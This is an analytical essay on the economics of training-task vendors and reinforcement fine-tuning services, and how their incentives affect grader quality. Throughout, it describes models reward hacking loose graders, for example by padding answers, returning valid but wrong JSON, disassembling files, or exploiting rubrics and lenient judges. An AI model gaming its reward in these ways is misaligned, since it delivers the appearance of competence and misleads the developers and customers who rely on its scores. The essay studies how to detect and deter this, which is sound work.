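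Production doesn't change, so demand for workers doesn't either, which avoids the wage effect that could outweigh the benefits of simply increasing verification. The shared loss becomes less likely, which makes useful work more attractive to the agents. People are better off even in cases where more verification at the same capacity would have made them worse off.

This result assumes that all firms shift their spending together, since a firm that shifts alone bears the whole adjustment and has almost no effect on the shared risk. It also assumes that the shift is small and starts from a point where owners have chosen both kinds of spending well and agents still divert something. The feedback from shared risk to diversion must also be weak enough that it does not amplify itself without limit.

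The result applies to an economy with one sector and a fixed number of workers. In Pinter's two-sector example, firms in one sector invest too little in AI capacity, because expanding it raises prices in the other sector and draws the agents there back to useful work. A rule that cut capacity everywhere could do harm in such an economy. The assumption that the shared loss doesn't affect the proxy score matters less. Without it, the feedback would disappear, but reduced diversion would still make the loss less likely.

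Verification is probably less reliable than the formula for ψ implies. Under the formula, every additional dollar spent on verification makes the proxy score less attractive, but Rajan found that a model judge can approve repairs that don't work. A firm that moved money from computing power to such repairs would lose useful work and get little in return. Verification can also stop working when a stronger model arrives. The formula leaves this out, because ψ falls only when the owner spends more and never rises by itself.

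Pinter's model also doesn't separate AI developers from their customers. The firm that pays for verification owns the agent and loses its own production when the agent cheats, so it has a strong reason to check even if it ignores everyone else. An AI developer often lacks this reason, because the lost work belongs to its customers. If it counts only a tenth of their loss, it values $100 of benefit to them at $10. This $90 gap is far larger than the $8 by which owners in the table overestimate the extra output, so developers are much more likely to check too little than the firms in the model.

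## Competition among companies that sell training tasks

A developer may ignore most of the harm that hackable tasks cause after release, but it still wastes computing power on them, so it has some reason to demand good graders from its vendors. Whether competition between vendors leads to good graders depends largely on how well developers can judge a task before paying for it.

### Sellers and buyers

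In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 start-ups selling environments. Almost all had fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers, so losing one customer can mean losing most of their income. A researcher at a newer AI developer told Barber and Denain about contracts worth $300,000 to $500,000. At the usual prices, a $400,000 contract buys 200 to 2,000 tasks.

The older data suppliers are far larger. Mercor, which pays experts to write tasks and rubrics, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of it from companies that develop foundation models. The Information took these figures from a financial document, according to a Chinese summary by 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation* (Riley, 2026) reports that Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody,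 has claimed annualised revenue of more than $2 billion in June. That is about $167 million a month, against an average of $102 million over the half-year, so the two figures are consistent only if sales grew very quickly in the spring. Both cover all of Mercor's sales, including work that involves no graders.

Mercor is also gaining skills by buying competitors. In July it acquired Deeptune, a start-up that builds copies of office software for agents to practise in, on undisclosed terms. Foody had invested in Deeptune a few months earlier, and he told Lazarus (2026) in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* that his main reason was a possible acquisition. In November Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, which reflects the sales investors expect but isn't evidence of how good its graders are.

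Figures for the other large suppliers are older or less certain. Kourabi and Patel believed in January that Surge AI's annualised revenue was close to $1 billion, but Sacra's *Surge AI* estimates that it had already reached $1.2 billion in 2024. Turing said its revenue tripled to $300 million in 2024, according to Reuters' *AI data startup Turing triples revenue to $300 million* (2025). Chinese investors are funding cheaper rivals. One was valued at $1 billion with only $30 million in orders, according to The Information's *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*.

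Training tasks have few large buyers. Sacra attributes Surge AI's growth mainly to about 12 AI developers. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, is often a new company's first customer, and probably wants many vendors so that environments become a cheap commodity. They believe that OpenAI buys from fewer vendors but spends more, and that individual research teams at Google DeepMind choose what to buy. None of the three companies has confirmed this account.

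### Why competition can lower quality

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof used the example of second-hand cars to explain how hidden quality can drive good products out of a market. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. At that price, some owners of good cars prefer to keep them. This lowers the average quality of the cars on sale, so buyers offer less and more owners of good cars keep them, until, in the extreme case, only the worst cars are left.

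The same thing could happen with training tasks. Suppose a careful vendor pays an expert $150 to spend an extra hour looking for loopholes in each task. The numbers here are invented, although Foody has used $150 an hour as an example rate.

| | Careful vendor | Careless vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Hackable tasks | 5% | 20% |
| Cost of producing a task | $1,000 | $850 |
| Average worth of a task to the developer | $1,200 | $900 |

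In this example, a careful vendor spends $1,000 to make a task worth $1,200 to the developer, and a careless vendor spends $850 to make one worth $900. The difference in worth is based on a loss to the developer of $2,000 per hackable task. If half the vendors are careful and the developer can't tell which, an average task is worth $1,050 to it. If it pays that much, a careful vendor earns $50 per task and a careless one earns $200. If fewer than a third of the vendors are careful, an average task is worth less than $1,000, and careful vendors can't cover their costs. Price competition makes this worse, because a careless vendor can charge $900 and still make money. The developer then buys tasks that create at most $50 of value beyond their cost, when careful ones would have created $200.

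Unlike the owner of a used car, who usually knows its faults, a vendor may not know about the loopholes in its own tasks, because they often appear only in training. At a venture capital firm's event, recorded in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Foody described how Mercor checks its graders. Mercor has a model attempt a task ten times, scores the attempts, and has other models and people check the scores. If a model tries a particular hack in one attempt in a hundred, the hack has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in ten attempts and a 47 percent chance of appearing in 64, the number DeepSeek used per question. The developer will therefore probably find the loophole before the vendor does, unless a reviewer notices it without seeing it used.

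The vendor is choosing how hard to check the task's quality more than it is hiding that quality. The effect on the market is similar to that of hiding it, because checking costs money and a developer that can't see how much checking the vendor did won't pay extra for it.

### Testing tasks before paying

The developer's most direct remedy is to test a sample. Suppose it draws 50 tasks at random from a large batch, attacks their graders, and rejects the batch if it finds more than five hackable. If the attacks find every loophole, this rule rejects about 95 percent of batches from the careless vendor in the table and about 4 percent of those from the careful one. For programming tasks, attacking 50 graders would cost about $15 at the price Rajan measured. Office tasks, which often have no reference solution, are harder to test this way.

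If the developer pays only for batches it accepts, even a poor test can be enough to deter vendors from skipping the check. At a price of $1,100 per task, a careless vendor saves $150 per task by skipping the check but loses $1,100 per task whenever the developer rejects its batch. A test that catches 14 percent of careless batches cancels the saving, provided that it rarely rejects careful ones and the vendor can't sell rejected batches elsewhere. With several developers in the market, the vendor often could sell them elsewhere, and the least demanding buyer would end up with the tasks that others had rejected.

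Payment on acceptance also creates risks for the vendor. A developer could examine a task, reject it and train on it anyway, and the vendor would have trouble finding out. A start-up with one customer may be unable to pay its experts for months while the developer decides. Both problems give vendors a reason to offer a small trial batch first.

Trial batches may not represent later deliveries, because a vendor can put its best people on the first 50 tasks and hire quickly for the next 5,000. One founder told Barber and Denain that maintaining quality while scaling up was the "number one bottleneck". A developer therefore learns more from checking a random sample of each delivery than from a trial at the start.

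The test should also come from someone other than the vendor. Riley reports that Mercor builds a custom benchmark for each of its business customers and starts their training from it. If the benchmark and the training tasks share a blind spot, a good benchmark score won't reveal it.

### Repeat orders and reputation

A vendor that hopes for further orders has a reason to check even when the developer can't test a delivery in advance. Let *m* be the profit per task of a careful vendor and *g* the saving from skipping the check. Let δ be the chance that another order follows if the developer has no complaint, and *d* the chance that the developer discovers careless work and stops buying. Over a series of equal orders, a careful vendor can expect to earn

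$$\frac{m}{1-\delta}$$

for each task in the first order, and a careless one

$$\frac{m+g}{1-\delta(1-d)}$$

Being careful pays at least as well if

$$m\,\delta\,d \;\ge\; g\,(1-\delta)$$

At a price of $1,100, the careful vendor earns $100 per task and could save $150 by not checking its tasks. If the developer discovers careless work half the time, checking is worth the expense to the vendor as long as the chance of another order is at least 75 percent. If the developer discovers it only a tenth of the time, the chance must be at least about 94 percent.

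The condition also explains how competition can weaken reputation as an incentive. When rivals push the price down to $1,000, *m* is zero and the vendor has no future profit to protect. If Anthropic is trying to turn environments into a commodity, it should get lower prices, but its vendors would have less reason to check for faults that Anthropic can't detect. Price competition does little harm when Anthropic can detect the faults itself. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic requires vendors to use particular sandbox frameworks in most fields and has built a platform for dealing with vendors. Common formats would make it easier to run the same automatic tests on every vendor's tasks.

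Developers are willing to leave a large supplier. Kourabi and Patel report that several mostly stopped buying from Scale AI after its deal with Meta, to keep Meta from learning what data they wanted. Scale AI's revenue had been more than $1.4 billion in 2024. Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor lost Meta as a customer after hackers stole the company's data in March 2026. The stolen records included details of how Meta builds its reinforcement learning pipelines.

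In both cases, the customers left to protect confidential information, not because the tasks were bad. A data breach makes headlines, but a developer may never trace a loose grader, one fault among thousands of tasks, to a particular vendor. Foody told Lazarus that every frontier lab had expanded its business with Mercor since the breach. That is a vendor's claim, and it is hard to reconcile with Meta's departure unless he didn't count Meta. Lazarus suggested that the leading developers may have nowhere else to buy on such a scale. If so, Mercor is unlikely to lose their orders over a few loose graders.

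### An auction for data of unknown quality

Developers could also make vendors compete on stated quality as well as price. In *Buying Data of Unknown Quality*, Hu, Wainwright and Bates (2026) design such an auction for data used in statistical estimation. They describe quality with a number *V*, which is lower when each sample carries more information. The buyer multiplies each seller's price by that seller's *V* to get a price per unit of information, and chooses the seller with the lowest. It then pays the winner the runner-up's price per unit of information.

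For example, one seller asks $100 per sample and has a *V* of 4, and another asks $300 and has a *V* of 1. Their scores are 400 and 300. The lower score wins, so the seller with the higher price is chosen and receives $400 per sample. The buyer's loss compared with an ideal purchase grows with the gap between the two best scores, so the buyer benefits when several good sellers compete closely.

This works only if the buyer knows *V*. If the buyer relied on the sellers' word, the winner could claim a *V* of 0.5 and receive the same total for half as many samples. Hu and colleagues therefore add a statistical test of the delivered data that voids the contract if the data fall too far short of the claim. They prove that, under mild conditions, even a lenient test makes nearly honest claims close to the best strategy, and that the remaining distortion disappears as the buyer purchases more data.

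The result supports paying more for claimed quality and then checking the claim on delivery, but it doesn't carry over directly to training tasks. It assumes each seller's quality is fixed, whereas a vendor decides how much to check its tasks. It also treats bad data as only less informative, so a buyer can make up for low quality by buying more. But if 1,000 tasks share a loophole, buying another 1,000 like them only gives the model more practice at exploiting it.

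### Whether bad tasks drive out good ones

The public evidence doesn't show buyers refusing to pay for careful work or careful vendors leaving the market, as would happen if training tasks worked like the used cars in Akerlof's model. However, that evidence comes mostly from buyers and sellers with an interest in how the market looks.

The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently ranked resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of a good task, even though models had become less prone to hacking over the previous year. That tells us what buyers want, not what they can recognise. A better sign is that one founder couldn't increase revenue because it was too hard to produce more tasks of the required quality. If customers couldn't tell good tasks from bad ones, the founder could simply have lowered the standard and sold more. (A founder also has an obvious reason to describe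 the company's standards as high.)

A researcher's complaint to Barber and Denain about buggy copies of websites is weaker evidence of a bad market than it sounds. It doesn't show how many of the copies anyone bought, and the researcher could easily tell they were bad, whereas a hidden loophole is much harder to spot.

Reflection AI's experience is more informative because the company compared tasks from several sources. It found vendors' work good but expensive, and accepted some of their terminal tasks. It rejected the free public terminal tasks as not good enough, but used public software and mathematics tasks after heavy filtering. Paying for tasks seems to have bought some quality, which is the opposite of what happens when bad products take over a market.

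Vendors' tasks still had faults. Reflection AI expanded its quality checks when it found systemic flaws in "batches of vendor or synthetic tasks". It doesn't report what share of tasks it rejected from each source, so we can't tell how much better the vendors' tasks were. Reflection AI is also a customer of Mercor, according to 茄子, and companies seldom criticise their suppliers in public.

Prices don't show whether buyers reward quality. Foody told a Sequoia Capital audience that Mercor's tasks cost from $50 to $10,000, and he explained the prices mainly by how many hours the experts work and how much the task is worth to the customer. A task could cost $10,000 because an expert spent weeks writing it and still have a loose rubric.

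Hidden quality is probably a smaller problem for programming tasks than for office work. It should also be smaller for developers such as Reflection AI, which run their own checks on everything they buy. Mercor has a reason to make checking cheaper, because it has told investors to expect a gross margin of 46 percent next year, up from 33 percent in the second quarter. A 33 percent margin is $660 on a $2,000 task. Mercor could afford to add an hour of review at $150, but that would cut the margin to about 26 percent.

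### Tasks that developers build themselves

A developer that doesn't trust what vendors sell can build its own tasks. Barber and Denain give other reasons to do so: avoiding vendors' margins, keeping training plans secret, and using expertise the developer already has, for instance in AI research. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building an in-house data team to depend less on outside suppliers, and that xAI has hired its own tutors from the start.

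A company that builds its training tasks in-house saves less than a vendor's full margin. At Mercor's second-quarter margin, $100 million of purchases would include $33 million beyond the direct cost of the work, but that money also pays for recruiting, software and management, which an in-house team needs too. Foody argues that few companies can match a large vendor's economies of scale, a claim that helps Mercor sell its services.

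The bigger advantage of building graders in-house may be information, because the people who build them can see what happens in training. Reflection AI ran early batches of its machine-made terminal tasks all the way through training, found ambiguous instructions and hackable graders, and used these findings to improve the process that wrote the tasks. A vendor can do this only if its customers tell it what went wrong.

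In-house tasks also had loopholes. Some of Reflection AI's synthetic tasks required the agent to work with a program without knowing its inner workings, but the agent had access to the file and could take it apart. The company also ran the grader in the same software environment as the agent at first, but later separated the two because sharing an environment made hacking easier. A developer that had bought these tasks would have had to persuade the vendor to rebuild them, and might have had to pay for the change.

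In-house production works best where software can run and check the answer. Foody argues that people have to write the tasks for most other work, because a model asked to list its own mistakes might get half of them right and half wrong. He sells access to such people, but Reflection AI's results partly support him, since more than half of its synthetic office tasks failed a final review. Developers may therefore build easy-to-check tasks themselves and keep buying hard-to-check ones. If they do, the difficulty of judging quality will become a bigger problem in the remaining market, even if vendors are no more careless than before.

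Mercor's mix of customers is also likely to change. 茄子 reports that it expects developers of foundation models to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, with AI start-ups and large businesses making up most of the rest. Many of these buyers will have less experience finding loopholes, so they will put less pressure on vendors to remove them.

### Exclusive and shared tasks

Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals, which keep a task from the buyer's competitors, cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. Most of the specialised start-ups sell under exclusive contracts, according to Kourabi and Patel. Mercor makes both kinds of deal, with separate teams that work for one customer only and ready-made collections that it sells to several customers, mostly newer AI developers. It says it has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on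 these collections.

The higher price of an exclusive sale mainly compensates the vendor for the sales it gives up, and doesn't in itself pay for better checking. A vendor earns about the same from one exclusive buyer as from four or five ordinary ones, and the check costs the same in both cases. Exclusivity gives the vendor a stronger reason to check only if it increases profit or makes further orders more likely. The exclusive buyer has a clear reason to do its own checking, because it has paid more and doesn't share the benefit with competitors.

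Checking tasks before the sale is more valuable when they are non-exclusive, because it protects several developers at once. In the earlier worked example, having engineers repair the graders cost about $40 more per task than machine repair and was worthwhile only if a hackable task cost at least $620. If a hackable task costs each of five developers $150, none of them would hire engineers alone, even though their combined loss is $750. The vendor could have the repairs done once and charge each buyer $8 more per task, and each would save $9.60 in expected losses. But buyers would still need some way to test quality to be confident that the vendor had done the work.

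More buyers also have more chances to find a fault. If each of five buyers independently has a 30 percent chance of finding and reporting a loophole, the chance that at least one does so is 83 percent. But a report helps the buyer's competitors, because the vendor can repair the task for everyone. A buyer might prefer to drop the task quietly and let its rivals keep training on it, whereas an exclusive buyer has no such reason to keep silent.

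If a loose grader is sold non-exclusively and nobody reports the fault, several developers' models may learn the same shortcut. Not every model would learn it, since models differ in which shortcuts they find during training. But customers who notice it in one model can't be sure of avoiding it by switching to another. A developer that uses a competitor's model as a judge could also miss the shortcut, because the judge's own training may have rewarded it.

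Exclusive contracts prevent AI developers from buying the same task, but tasks from the same vendor can still share flaws. Mercor's chief executive writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that AI developers and business customers draw on the same experts, evaluation methods and training infrastructure, and presents this as an advantage. It is an advantage when the methods are good, but if Mercor's standard way of writing a rubric has a gap, separate teams could reproduce it in tasks for every customer. Turing claims on its website to work with all nine frontier labs, so one vendor's mistake could reach most of the leading models.

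## Competition among fine-tuning services

The customer usually writes the grader, so a fine-tuning service is paid whether the model learns the task or only learns to score well on the grader.

### How a business buys training

In OpenAI's guide, the customer writes a grader, uploads prompts and sets some aside for validation, starts the job, monitors it, and deploys the finished model. The guide's example is a model that answers security questionnaires for a company. When asked whether the company has a dedicated security team, the model has to give a label of "yes", "no" or "needs review" and explain it using the company's security policy. A text-matching grader compares the label with the correct one, a model judge scores the explanation from 0 to 1, and each provides half the reward.

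OpenAI is leaving the market for reinforcement fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations* page, o4-mini was due to shut down on October 23, 2026, along with the versions customers had trained. OpenAI's guide lists no other model for reinforcement fine-tuning, so customers seem to have no OpenAI model left to train this way.

Fireworks AI, which runs open-weight models for other companies, paused managed reinforcement fine-tuning on October 1, and customers can no longer fine-tune 70 models there, according to its *Changelog* (2026). The company has also removed its hosted graders and evaluation jobs, according to *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (removed)*. Customers can still use its Training API, where they write the training loop and compute the reward with their own code. In exchange, they can adjust all of a model's weights and train on much longer texts.

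Amazon, by contrast, has expanded its reinforcement fine-tuning services. Bedrock began offering reinforcement fine-tuning in December 2025 with one of Amazon's own models and added two open-weight models in February, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026). A month later, Amazon added 12 models to a second service, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026). Microsoft offers reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini through its Foundry platform and, since May, of GPT-5 under what it calls "gated" general availability.

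Two newer companies sell more flexible services. Thinking Machines Lab opened its service, Tinker, to all customers in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Prime Intellect runs the training, and the customer supplies an environment and a rubric.

| Service | Who supplies the grader | What the customer pays |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (closing) | Customer | $100 per training hour, plus a model judge's tokens |
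| Amazon Bedrock | Customer, with templates available | $80 per training hour for either open-weight model |
| Microsoft Foundry | Customer, from several grader types | Training and grading charges, with a pause at $5,000 |
| Fireworks Training API | Customer's own code | Per token on shared machines; dedicated machines also available |
| Tinker | Customer's own code | Per token, with separate rates for reading, generating and training |
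| Prime Intellect | Customer's environment and rubric | Per token or per GPU-hour (sources disagree) |

The Bedrock price comes from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock*, and the description of Tinker's charges comes from Huynh's *Tinker Model Pricing* (2026). Prime Intellect's documentation describes per-token pricing, but Sacra's *Prime Intellect* reports that the company charged by the GPU-hour as of October 2026. The table omits Google and Together AI, which also sell fine-tuning.

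### The same job with two graders

The choice of grader can change the bill severalfold. Suppose the company with the security questionnaires has 200 questions, and the model attempts each one eight times in each of ten passes through the data, for a total of 16,000 attempts. Assume that training with a text-matching grader takes four hours, like the successful run in OpenAI's billing guide.

An ordinary model judge might read 1,500 tokens per attempt, including the policy, and write 200. This estimate assumes that waiting for the judge adds an hour to training, an increase close to the 25.7 percent that the second grader added in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. OpenAI warns that a judge that reasons before answering may take ten times as long, so the estimate for that kind of judge is ten added hours and 2,000 tokens written per attempt.

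| Grader | Training time | Training at Bedrock's $80 an hour | Judge's tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching | 4 hours | $320 | $0 | $320 |
| Ordinary judge (DeepSeek V3.2) | 5 hours | $400 | $21 | $421 |
| Reasoning judge (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 14 hours | $1,120 | $736 | $1,856 |

The hourly rate and token prices are published, and the second judge's token prices come from OpenAI's *Pricing*. The times and token counts are assumptions. The calculation also assumes that the customer pays separately for the judge's tokens and that the service can't make up for the judge's delay by doing other work while it waits.

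For the ordinary judge, the extra training time costs about four times as much as the tokens. Slow grading therefore raises the training bill on a service that charges by the hour, even when the judge itself is cheap, but not on one that charges per token. If each attempt has 1,000 tokens, the training charge for Qwen3-8B on Tinker would be about $7 at the price Huynh gives, however long the judge takes. The $7 isn't comparable with the $320, because Tinker charges separately for generating the attempts and Qwen3-8B is much smaller than the model in the table. The judge would cost $21 on either service.

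Text matching, the cheapest grader, checks only the label. If the three labels are equally common, a model that guesses passes a third of the time, even if its explanation is nonsense. The judge reads the explanation but may give credit for claims that aren't in the policy. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a cheap judge increasingly gave undeserved credit during training and that a stronger one did not.

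Checking by hand is also expensive at this scale. An employee who takes three minutes per answer needs an hour and a half to review 30 passing answers. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier for engineers, this costs $150, almost half the price of the text-matching run. The review is probably still worth the money, because if 10 percent of the passing answers are wrong, a random sample of 30 has a 96 percent chance of including at least one wrong answer.

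### What the services check

Most checks that services provide test whether the grader runs. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* lists one command that validates a grader and another that runs it. During training, OpenAI also reports how often each grader fails with an error. These tools would find a misspelled field name, but a grader that gives full marks to nonsense can run without errors.

*What's New in Azure AI Foundry Finetuning* (Lee, 2025) introduces a Microsoft feature that automatically evaluates the model at each checkpoint (a saved version of the model). On Bedrock, customers can examine intermediate checkpoints and compare the finished model with the original. Tinker lets customers send prompts to a model that is still training. These features make reward hacking easier to notice if the customer reads the outputs, but none of them tests whether a wrong answer can earn reward, as Rajan's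 audit did.

The same grader calculates the training and validation rewards, so a trick that works on every prompt raises both together. Microsoft advises customers to suspect reward hacking if the two rewards diverge significantly, but a divergence is a better sign of memorised training examples than of reward hacking.

OpenAI's handling of checkpoints could make things worse, because the service keeps the three with the highest average validation reward. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the model's true quality peaked after 200 steps while the reward kept rising. In a run like that, OpenAI's rule would tend to delete the best version and keep the ones that had learned the most hacking. The evaluation platform where customers could compare earlier outputs was due to close on November 30, with a guide for moving to another tool, Promptfoo.

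Some services also limit how thorough a grader can be. On Microsoft's platform, a Python grader gets one processor core, two minutes and no network access. That is enough for comparing labels but may be too little for building a large program and running its tests. Microsoft is previewing graders that run on the customer's own servers, which would avoid these limits.

The available judges can also limit a service. In April 2026, Microsoft added GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it to its older selection of judges. Customers who train GPT-5 with one of these judges are using a weaker model to grade a stronger one. Gupta and Joshi's survey showed that a judge can miss many more wrong answers when a stronger model writes them.

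### What customers hear about reward hacking

The larger services warn their customers about problems with graders. OpenAI's guide says that a model may have learned to "reward hack your grader" and recommends inspecting its behaviour on representative prompts before deployment. Microsoft advises customers to put a disproportionate share of the work into the grader, test on varied real-world inputs, and require critical intermediate steps, such as looking up a record before changing it.

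Fireworks AI's older guide, *Evaluators*, gives unusually concrete examples of flawed graders. One that rewards length may teach a model to write long nonsense, and one that checks only whether an answer is valid JSON (a standard data format) may teach it to return valid but wrong JSON. The guide advises customers to test the grader on handmade good and bad examples before training. This costs very little, but the bad examples can include only those the customer has thought of.

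Other advice is too reassuring. The Fireworks guide calls reinforcement fine-tuning "noise tolerant", which is partly true for random errors but not for errors the model can trigger. *How to build effective reward functions with AWS Lambda for Amazon Nova*, an AWS article copied by HKU SPACE, says that scoring several criteria at once prevents models from exploiting simplistic rewards. But Mahmoud and colleagues' models exploited rubrics, which also score many criteria at once.

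Advice on saving money can also conflict with advice on quality. OpenAI recommends the smallest judge that meets the customer's quality requirements, and Microsoft recommends starting with its cheapest judge and moving to better ones later. Both recommendations make sense only if the customer can measure a judge's quality, including on the unusual answers that a model produces after a few hundred steps of training.

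### Why a service might not check

A service that charges by the hour or token earns as much from a hacked run as from an honest one. It may even earn more. A model that learns to pad its answers uses more tokens and more time, and a customer who discovers a hack, repairs the grader and trains again pays for two runs. (Some hacks have the opposite effect. A model that learns to submit empty answers uses hardly any tokens.)

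Under OpenAI's billing rules, if training fails because of an error on OpenAI's side, the customer doesn't pay for the lost work. In one of OpenAI's examples, a job trains for three hours but loses the last hour in a crash, and OpenAI charges $200 instead of $300. The rule gives OpenAI a reason to prevent crashes, but a customer whose grader has a loophole still pays for every hour. Liability terms on other services also leave the risk of a faulty grader with customers.

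Customers may also put little pressure on services to check graders, because price and headline scores are easier to compare than grader quality. Amazon announced its service under the title *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains on average* (2025). If that is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 30 to 50 percent. Customers can't use such an average to predict how their own graders will perform. Fireworks AI's instructions for planning a job refer customers to a page called "Price vs Tinker". A service that spent money on auditing graders would look worse on such a page unless customers could see what the audit was worth.

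When OpenAI's fine-tuning service was new, the forum post *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible* raised the concern that OpenAI had an incentive to make the service cheaper even if this made the training less effective, and that customers had no standard benchmark to help them notice. A bad result can come from a poor service, a poor grader or a task that doesn't suit the method, and a customer with one run can't easily tell which.

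Small customers have the most difficulty detecting reward hacking. Microsoft suggests starting with 10 to 100 examples. If a customer has 100 and sets aside 20 for an independent test, a measured accuracy of 80 percent has a margin of error of about 18 points. The customer could lose 10 points of real accuracy to reward hacking and not notice. Even with 100 test examples, the margin would be about 8 points.

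### Why a service might check anyway

A customer whose model fails in use may not come back. Services that also charge for running the finished model, as Bedrock does, have more to lose, because a customer might use a good model for months after a training run of a few hours. In the example above, the customer pays $320 once for training. If the same customer would have spent a hypothetical $200 a month on running the model, a year of lost use costs the service $2,400 in revenue. The risk of that loss could give the service a good reason to run a 30-cent check on each task.

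A service has less incentive to check a customer's grader if the customer would blame itself for reward hacking. A customer that wrote the grader and was warned about hacking might repair the grader and stay with the service. It could also give up on reinforcement learning, which would hurt every service, including those that had checked graders carefully.

Shared tools can reduce what each customer pays. AWS provides seven ready-made grader templates. In a hypothetical case where 500 customers use a template, a thorough $5,000 check of it would cost $10 per customer. Any loophole in the template would also affect all 500. Developers can share whole environments through Prime Intellect's Environments Hub, which Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* discusses with the company's staff. Having more users could help uncover faults, provided that they report them.

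A company can also sell verification, as Mercor does with its custom benchmarks. This carries a risk of shared blind spots, but it helps customers more than only renting out machines does.

Privacy can make it harder for a service to learn from its customers' mistakes. AWS tells customers that their training data stay private and that it doesn't use them to improve public models. This policy still allows automatic warnings within a customer's own account, but a service that discovers a new hack in one customer's run may have to be careful about how it describes the hack to other customers.

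### Whether competition has changed checking

No public survey or independent test shows whether competition has led services or their customers to check graders more. The available case studies come from companies with something to sell. Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence* reports that the software company Zapier used Prime Intellect's platform to build a benchmark of 600 tasks and caught reward hacking in live metrics. It gives no count of the hacks and no estimate of what they would have cost. The page also reports that a model the finance company Ramp trained to search spreadsheets was 4 percent more accurate and 27 percent faster than Claude Opus 4.6. Intel Capital, an investor in Prime Intellect, repeats the speed figure and adds that Prime Intellect has more than 6,000 customers. These figures don't measure the grader's errors, though a model that beats a strong competitor may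 well have had a good grader.

The most detailed outside comparison examines speed and cost. Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, trained large open-weight models with several software frameworks and compared the cost with Tinker's. Prime Intellect supplied recipes and hardware and gave feedback on the article, which still criticises the company's sandboxes for failures that ruined many runs. In one experiment, the training chips spent 74 percent of the time waiting for attempts to finish. Reducing that wait could save much more than most grader checks cost, so services and reviewers have good reason to concentrate on it. But the analysis takes the graders' scores as given, so a fast service with hackable graders would do well in it.

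The recent withdrawals have left customers with more of the work on graders. Fireworks has stopped hosting graders, and on two of the services that remain open, the customer's own code computes the reward. The service may never see that code, in which case it can't test it. Whether this means less checking depends on who the remaining customers are. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, told Tessl that a small elite of companies such as Cursor and Cognition now trains models continuously, while everyone else improves the prompts and tools around a model. If Voss is right, the average customer may be checking graders more carefully than two years ago, even though the services do less. Price competition may not have caused the withdrawals, since weak demand would also explain them.

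A controlled test could at least show how the services compare. Researchers would open ordinary customer accounts and submit the same prompts and starting model to each service with four graders, one sound and three with a planted loophole. They would score the finished models with an exact grader withheld from the services, and record which services gave a warning and when. The sound grader would show whether a service warns about everything. The comparison could start with Bedrock and Tinker, which both list gpt-oss-20b (Tinker's listing is in Thinking Machines' *Model Lineup*). Five runs per grader on each of four services would make 80 runs, costing about $26,000 at $320 each.

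The researchers could measure the effect of competition only by repeating the test as services enter the market, leave it or cut their prices. They would also need to ask customers how many hours they spend checking their graders, because a service could leave more of that work to its customers.
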